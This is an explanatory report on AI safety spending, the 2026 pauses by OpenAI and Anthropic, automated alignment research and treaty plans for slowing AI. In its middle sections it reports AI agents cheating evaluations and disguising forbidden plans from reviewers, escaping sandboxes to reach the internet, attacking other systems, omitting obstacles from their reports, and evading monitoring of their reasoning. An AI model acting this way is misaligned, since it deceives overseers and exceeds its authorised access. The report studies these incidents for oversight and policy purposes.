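The most detailed public figures are counts of papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences by title and abstract. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a similar method to ten conferences, three of them on AI ethics, and found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

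Other definitions of safety research give very different totals. Both of those counts put fairness and the reliability of ordinary systems in categories separate from safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) includes reliability but covers only generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. By its count, safety made up 20% of companies' papers and 14% of universities' between January 2020 and March 2025. ETO's *AI safety* searches a much wider literature, and its figures imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide from 2019 to 2024. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the field has no accepted definition, so anyone counting safety research has to write their own.

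Counting papers gives a student project the same weight as a year's work on thousands of chips. It also misses unpublished work inside companies, and the reports and blog posts where much safety research appears. Many of the papers counted have little to do with an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Only nine were about control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is working against its supervisors).

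Staff figures are rougher. In 2025 Stephen McAleese added up his estimates for the AI safety organisations he could identify and got about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them in technical research. A list like this misses people who do safety work at organisations known for something else.

According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 120 of the conference safety papers credit Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), compared with ten for the next largest charitable funder. But only 150 of the 954 safety papers checked from 2026 were linked to any specialist safety organisation or funder, so adding up those organisations' budgets would miss most of the field.

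Government spending figures usually cover AI as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports $20.4 billion in US public contracts and grants for every kind of AI from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The share of developers' compute that goes to safety would be more informative than any of these counts. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had already secured, over four years. The team's goal was to find a way to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, mainly by building an automated safety researcher.

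Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to the 20% of compute OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

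The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of that year and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the first figure is 20,000 chips, or about 1.2% of the second. (If the promise also covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the share would be somewhat higher.)

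Developers were hardly more open in 2025 than in 2023, when OpenAI made its promise. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that their average score on a transparency index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. They disclosed less about compute, among other things, although new criteria may explain part of the fall. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, but that wouldn't show how much goes to safety.

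### How outsiders rate the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the broadest independent ratings. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the three companies' scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 out of 4, respectively. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

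The grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole. The top grade was a C-, up from a D a year earlier, and most companies got a D or less. The experts relied on published material and a company survey, so a company's grade partly depends on how open it is.

Another approach is to test the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. In one set of tests, models could exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers, so one company can do very well on one kind of safety and badly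 on another. Neither these results nor the grades show how much a developer spent on safety.

### Why companies may spend too little

Suppose a safety project costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of an AI disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, the project is worth $10 billion to the world. But the owners of a company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so the project is worth only $0.5 billion to them, and they have no financial reason to pay for it.

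Three such companies would together gain $1.5 billion, more than the project costs. But each would do best if the other two paid, so the project may still not happen. Grey and Segerie point out that this kind of coordination failure can occur even when everyone agrees that the danger is real.

Safety results are also harder to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares safety research with capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can train a model, check its benchmark score, change something and try again. Safety researchers cannot release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they use indirect tests and must judge what the results mean. A manager dividing chips between the two teams may therefore have clear evidence of progress from the capabilities team but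 only a disputed argument from the safety team.

Companies have reasons to fund safety work that customers notice. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that companies' safety papers focused on testing models and on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The papers gave little attention to risks that appear after deployment. Companies are therefore likely to underinvest most where a failure would hurt people who aren't customers, or where no failure has happened yet.

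Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could fill such gaps with tax incentives, compute, prizes or promises to buy a product once someone has invented it. Prizes would help least with the measurement problem, because judges need a way to tell who has won.

### How much time does thin spending save?

Suppose a developer spends 5% of its research effort on safety, the share that Gan assumed for the companies in a race. If it moved all of that to capabilities, the effort spent on capabilities would rise from 95% to 100% of the total, an increase of 5.3%. In the growth equation used earlier, the pace of progress depends on effort raised to the power *l*. At *l* = 1.4, the pace would rise by about 7% (1.053^1.4 ≈ 1.07).

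The table shows how this changes the timing of a milestone that is two years away when safety gets 5%. The last column uses 0.7 for *l*, half the original value, because 1.4 is surprisingly high.

| Share of effort spent on safety | Change in capabilities effort | Change in pace at *l* = 1.4 | Time to milestone at *l* = 1.4 | Time to milestone at *l* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +5.3% | +7% | 22.3 months | 23.2 months |
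| 5% | none | none | 24 months | 24 months |
| 10% | −5.3% | −7% | 25.9 months | 24.9 months |
| 20% | −16% | −21% | 30.5 months | 27.1 months |

Abandoning all safety research would save about seven weeks at the higher value of *l* and under four at the lower one. The true saving is probably smaller, because research effort is growing and most of the progress towards the milestone would therefore happen late in the two years, when a given amount of progress takes less time. Safety researchers may also be less productive at capabilities work than the people already doing it. In Gan's model, the same change saves about two weeks.

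The claim that underinvestment in safety brings an explosion forward looks stronger if a responsible developer would spend 20% on safety, because spending 5% instead would then bring it forward by three to six and a half months. But this assumes that extra safety research has to come out of the capabilities budget. If a developer raised new money for it, or a government paid, capabilities research could continue at the same speed.

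Cutting safety research affects safety much more than it affects timing. Suppose full automation of AI research is three years away, and working out how to supervise it would also take three years at present spending. If the developer halves its safety share to 2.5%, automation arrives about six weeks sooner at *l* = 1.4. If safety progress is proportional to effort, working out how to supervise it takes six years instead of three, so AI runs the research for about three years before anyone knows how to supervise it properly.

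### When weak safety research causes delay

Neglecting safety can also postpone an explosion. A developer that won't release or keep training a model until it passes safety tests may have to wait for researchers to fix whatever the model failed on. OpenAI, for example, shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Repeating one three-month training run would take more time than the developer in the table saved by abandoning safety research.

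This effect depends on developers stopping when a model fails a test. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach danger limits. Weaker pledges reduce the delay that a failed test causes.

Stopping a release may not stop research, because the developer can still use the model internally to build the next one, and that use would drive an intelligence explosion. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before a model goes into wide use inside the company, implying that the assessment currently comes afterwards.

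### Safety work that raises capabilities

Some safety research makes AI more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them on safety teams, developed in 2017. People compare pairs of outputs from a model, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model then trains to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The aim was to teach AI goals that people can recognise but can't write down precisely.

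In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version with this training to those of the original, which had 175 billion parameters. Giving the full-size model this extra training took about 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 itself. OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, released that November, whose success brought more money and competitors into AI.

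It is hard to say how much this sped up later advances. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that the effect was modest because developers would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that holding the method back would have created an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and then facing a more sudden jump. But a delay of even a year in ChatGPT's success would have delayed some of the investment in chips that followed. People's preferences are also an imperfect guide to safety, since a model can learn to give wrong answers that please its raters.

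Better supervision could have a similar effect in future. Anthropic's agents spend most of their session time waiting for people. If safety researchers found a reliable way to let agents work unattended, they would remove one of the main things slowing automated research, and an explosion could start sooner and more safely.

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an approach to such cases called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection is ready first. Christiano gave a reason to care more about the order in which technologies arrive than about overall speed. Growth has to level off eventually because of physical limits, so reaching that point somewhat sooner makes little difference to the distant future, but a catastrophe on the way could change it permanently.

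By this standard, a safety method that also raises capabilities is worth having if it brings safety forward by more than it brings the danger forward. Training on human feedback is hard to judge because it had large effects on both. Better tests for deception are easier to judge, since they help developers detect a danger without making a model much more useful.

### Can AI do the safety research?

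Many safety researchers hope to use the same automation that could advance AI faster than they can keep up. As Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan, each generation of AI would help make the next one safe, and people would hand over more of the work as they gained confidence in the AI.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that part of this could work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users, flattering them and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that damaged the model's general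 abilities were disqualified.

Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved results on all of them. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

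The contest heavily favored the agents. The people submitted an idea once and could not see how it did or improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their advantage was luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison. They note that researchers at frontier companies might have done better.

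They also tested whether a weaker model could correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on an automated behaviour test to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. But Sonnet was working directly towards that test, which makes its result look better than it is. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch's capabilities index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. During an intelligence explosion, the gap between a supervisor and its successor could be much wider.

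### Can safety research keep pace?

Researchers already knew how to measure the ten problems. Progress may be slower on dangers that nobody has seen yet, or that appear only when an agent works for days. If each of the 150 attempts had needed a week-long test instead of half an hour of training, five agents would have taken 30 weeks. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, AI would advance as much during a week-long test as it now does in ten weeks. Capabilities research has slow steps too, especially training runs, but researchers can measure more of its results quickly.

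Agents may also produce safety research that looks better than it is. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about honest mistakes, because AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

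Those mistakes are also likely to be related. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it only 0.1% of the time. If one hidden flaw causes all the errors, all three will pass it 10% of the time, which is 100 times as often. Copies of one AI share blind spots, so they could easily design three tests with the same flaw. In most sciences somebody would find the flaw by trying again, but here the first sign of it might be the release of a dangerous model.

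A developer could respond by assigning a larger share of its AI researchers to safety, which would be much quicker than hiring and training people. That would help with problems like the ten in the experiment, where more attempts produce better methods. It would help much less where checking an answer requires a long test, or where nobody knows what to test for.

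## Do pauses and slowdowns buy time?

If safety research falls behind, developers can slow down until it catches up. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, after incidents in which their AI agents got into computer systems without permission. The pauses lasted days or weeks and covered only part of each company's research, so they probably delayed any intelligence explosion by less than a month. Proposals to slow the whole industry aim for a year or more.

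### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's August pause. For two weeks OpenAI did no reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restarted those jobs one at a time. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when it had put new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

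OpenAI paused again in September, for 11 days. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This meant OpenAI couldn't use its best models for research, so the pause interrupted automated research more than the earlier one did, while it lasted. OpenAI still used AI agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

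OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says was due in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better model.

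It is unclear whether the wait fixed the problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. It may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level.

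Anthropic's pause was narrower. For several weeks it stopped using the riskier simulated tasks in training unreleased models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It resumed most of this training by the end of August, after building a system to detect escape attempts by models, but held back some tasks until people could review them. It also suspended cybersecurity tests by outside organisations until they agreed to stricter rules.

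In April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its practice tasks for about a month because staff were creating them faster than they could check them. It found faults in more than 10% of the tasks, including ways to score well by cheating, and put the faulty ones back only after fixing them. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

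Anthropic later tested the possible effects of such faults by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. None of the released models that Anthropic tested in the cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. This is good evidence that a slowdown can improve safety when engineers know what is wrong and can fix it within weeks.

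The August pause was less successful. OpenAI used it to harden its research systems, but a month later a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

The two companies' pauses overlapped in August, but each company was reacting to its own incidents. There is no public sign that a rival stopped training in September because OpenAI had. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

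OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, so they set it back by less than four weeks even if it made no progress during them and never caught up. Anthropic's pause had no obvious effect on its overall pace. METR's evaluators, who were at Anthropic from August to October, still judged that its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

The new safeguards could delay progress more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored models. If the same overhead applied to all its AI researchers, the same chips could run about a sixth fewer of them. OpenAI's compute has been doubling every six months, so growth at that rate would make up the loss in about seven weeks.

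### Calls for a slower pace

The best-known call for a pause is from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the thousands who signed it, but no frontier developer announced a pause.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement from July 2026, was more cautious. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to the think tank IFP. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to slow automated AI research, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories don't want a pause now but want the option of one later.

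Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, writing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- Frontier developers give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult.
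- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei does not want training to stop, but he thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer.

Gaining a year or two would take a much larger slowdown than anything companies tried in 2026. If critical capabilities are two years away at the present pace, gaining one year means slowing to two-thirds of that pace, and gaining two years means slowing to half. In the first section's example, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and half that pace is about 3.5-fold (√12). If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, compute could grow by only about 15% a year. So a limit on chips alone would have to stop almost all growth in compute to gain two years.

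A pause of fixed length may also be the wrong goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that pacing means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Under that approach, a pause might last 11 days if companies need to patch software, or it could last years if they need to solve an open research problem.

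Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. Musk supported Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding them back would do little to delay an intelligence explosion, since companies would still use them internally.

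China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei also wants tighter restrictions on selling chips to China. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questions the timing of an earlier appeal that Anthropic made in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public. A company's motives don't settle whether slowing down is a good idea, but they are a reason to want rules that outsiders can check.

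Other critics think Anthropic isn't cautious enough. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that the company pushes others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself.

### What happens to the unused chips

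An overhang is a stock of unused chips or algorithms that builds up during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the slowdown ends. A common objection to pauses that cover only training is that they could create an overhang.

Suppose all developers stop large training runs for a year but change nothing else. During that year, the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, so the first run after the pause can use about ten times as much effective compute as the last run before it. The table shows what happens if other activities stop too.

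| What stops for a year | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Effective compute available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 3.3x | 3x | 10x |
| Training runs and chip purchases | 1x | 3x | 3x |
| Training runs and algorithm research | 3.3x | 1x | 3.3x |
| All three | 1x | 1x | 1x |

In the first case, a milestone due during the pause arrives up to a year late, but one due a few months after the pause may hardly be late. A tenfold increase adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. That jump is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, but with no models in between for people to learn from. If all three activities stop, there is no jump, and later milestones arrive a full year late.

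The jump would probably be less than tenfold. Many algorithms show their benefits only in large training runs, so researchers would find fewer of them during a pause. If efficiency only doubled, the jump would be 6.6-fold. A long pause would also discourage investors from paying for more chips. A pause of a few months would affect the chip supply much less, because companies would finish the data centres already under construction.

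A ban on training could also leave developers free to use the new chips to run more AI systems as researchers. If those systems found better algorithms faster than people do now, the jump could be larger than tenfold. To delay an explosion reliably, a pause would have to limit the use of AI in research as well as the size of training runs.

The short pauses of 2026 created only a small overhang. At a tenfold yearly rate, growth in chips and algorithms over 11 days is about 7%.

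### What delay is worth

Delay mainly helps by giving safety researchers more time, provided that their work continues while capabilities research slows. In August, OpenAI's safety research could resume sooner than its other work because OpenAI moved it into its new, more secure research systems first. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Governments could also use the time to write laws, train inspectors, fix vulnerable software and stockpile medical supplies.

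The biggest drawback of a slowdown may be delayed medical progress. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But slowing frontier development would delay some cures more than others, because biologists could keep using existing models and new drugs would still need trials in patients.

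Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks what timing would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without a medical revolution. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

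About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone or end all deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then have to cut the chance of disaster by more than about 0.7 percentage points to save more of the people alive today than would die during the wait.

In Gan's model of the race between AI companies, each year of safety research cuts the chance of a later disaster to about 36% of what it was. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if the initial chance is above about 1%, a second year if it is above about 3%, and a third if it is above about 9%. People who estimate that chance differently can therefore disagree by several years about how long to delay.

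The assumption that AI would end all deaths makes delay look more harmful than it is. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, each threshold would be ten times lower. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in a disaster but little from a short delay. On the other hand, it favors delay by assuming that safety research works and that the extra time isn't wasted.

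Delay could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use powerful AI to repress people on an unprecedented scale. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If Chinese progress continued at the same speed, China would catch up after seven months if American developers stopped completely, or after 14 months if they slowed to half speed. Either way, the slowdown would have delayed American progress by only seven months.

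The existing lead is therefore too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. It might last longer than seven months if American developers slowed down, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would probably slow down too. Otherwise, America would have to lengthen its lead, for example through chip controls, or China would have to agree to slow down.

### Early or late?

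After a pause, developers can do the remaining work faster because they have more chips. This offsets more of the delay if the pause comes early, when most of the work is still to do. Pausing later reduces this effect, but the models already in use may be dangerous by then.

Gan's equations provide a way to compare the two. They cover the model's takeoff period, which lasts 18 months without a pause. The table adds a 12-month pause in which every developer stops capabilities research, while safety research continues and compute doubles every six months.

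| When the pause starts | How much later the period ends | Probability of catastrophe if developers keep using their models | Probability if they stop using them during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | not applicable | 75% | not applicable |
| Month 0 | 5 months | 52% | 51% |
| Month 11 | 9 months | 49% | 43% |
| Month 15 | 11 months | 65% | 48% |

A year-long pause at the start delays the end by only five months, because the developers resume with four times as much compute. If compute also stopped growing during the pause, the pause would delay the end by a full year and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 40%.

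Month 11 is the best date in the table to start a pause, whether or not developers keep using their models during it. By month 15, AI has made only half of its gain in capability, but at full speed the other half takes just three more months. Three-quarters of the total danger falls in those three months, so a pause starting at month 15 still prevents a lot of it. But using such advanced models for another year is itself risky, so the probability is 65% if developers keep using them and 48% if they don't.

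These figures depend on the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe and on safety research being equally productive throughout. If researchers learn much more from advanced models than from today's, a later pause looks better. If the most useful work is writing laws or improving defences against cyberattacks, which doesn't require advanced models, a pause is worth more early on.

Timing a pause would also be hard. Chan and colleagues have no precise test for when an explosion has begun, and a government that aimed for month 15 but acted three months late would miss the whole period. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) quotes their warning that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close." That is a reason to pause somewhat earlier than the equations suggest, and to prepare well before that. A government can stop training or limit the use of AI in research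 at short notice only if it already has the legal power and knows which data centres are doing the work.

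## Could rivals agree to develop AI together or more slowly, and prove that they comply?

A country that slows down alone soon loses its lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. That is about the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but a longer delay would require nearly every country with many AI chips to take part.

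Each country would also need compliance verification, meaning a way to check that the others are keeping to the agreement.

### Three ways to cooperate

Rivals could build advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and still fund jointly. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

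A joint project weakens the motive to race because the partners share the result. But pooling their chips also speeds up the work, so a joint project delays an intelligence explosion only if its members choose to go slowly and nobody outside is racing them. A member could also leave, take home what its scientists had learned, and try to win alone. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faces less of this risk because its members have little to gain by leaving to build a rival collider.

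A company can also promise to help a rival that is ahead. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Such a promise gives the leader one less reason to hurry. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, with billions of dollars at stake. Its help could also speed up the leader, and every other company could keep racing.

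Finally, rivals can accept the same limits while staying separate, so they don't have to share ownership. Each gives up its chance of winning only if the others do too, but cheating becomes more tempting because a lone cheater could win easily. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two newer plans are much more detailed. One would stop the development of more capable general AI, and the other would slow it down.

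### MIRI's plan to stop

Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI. Their draft sets limits on the number of calculations in a training run:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 calculations, or give an existing model more than 10^23 calculations of further training.
- A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
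- Smaller runs need no approval.

The top limit is a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a five-hundredth of that used to train Grok 4. Companies could still run the models they already have. Owners would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared data centre.

The draft also bans research into better training methods for general AI and into more efficient AI chips, with exceptions for specific uses such as drug discovery. A council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto a decision. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions, then possibly pre-emptive action to stop its project.

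Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign this agreement. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows. The full halt could last decades, until researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years.

The main objection is that a halt is unlikely to last that long. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades before they lapsed. If an AI halt collapsed, the race would start again, perhaps with the two countries on worse terms. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long the safety problems will take to solve. A five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially or might be too short, and governments that have prepared for a long halt can end it early. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to choose between ending the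 agreement and letting a secret project finish first.

Part of the plan is also out of date. In August 2025 it said that existing models were probably not capable enough to advance AI research much simply by running. A year later Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. A limit on training would still let developers use such models as researchers. The research ban would forbid this, but inspectors would have to distinguish an AI doing forbidden research from one answering customers, which is much harder than spotting a training run.

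### Plan A: slow down and share the research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, describes the main stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

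1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them all to data centres that each side can audit.
2. In the early 2030s, companies train better models under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts. Large numbers of these systems, confined to guarded data centres, work on making later AI safe.
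4. Around 2040, if people are confident in the results, development continues to superintelligence.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that all new training would stop while the countries negotiated the rules.

Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and let others examine their models. They would not be allowed to release the models for download, because a secret project could use them to start an intelligence explosion. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Publishing research could by itself slow the race, as it does in Gan's model.

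Plan A would punish cheating through a scheme called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips to stop its rival from taking them, so neither could use them to race.

It matters a great deal that this threat is real, because Plan A keeps adding data centres. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year for five years and the owners then failed to destroy them, the countries would resume the race with nearly a hundred times as much compute as when they signed. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, favours building the data centres only if both the verification and the destruction are reliable.

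The strongest objection is that the United States and China may be unable to agree on terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones the United States is least likely to accept. China would see a deal that kept the United States well ahead as a way of holding it back. A similar problem helped defeat the first plan for nuclear control. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear work, but would keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

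The AI Futures Project replies that China is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing, and that Americans who fear losing control of AI should also prefer the deal. This explains China's motive for agreeing better than America's. The project simply assumes in its scenario that the American government acts wisely, and it expects the leading AI companies to oppose the plan. Trump's view that there will be no second place makes a tie look even less attractive to Washington.

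Two other critics doubt that good monitoring is enough. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan lets each government see what the other is doing but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes that in most of the possible failures the plan itself lists, the monitoring works but people explain away the warnings.

### Finding the chips

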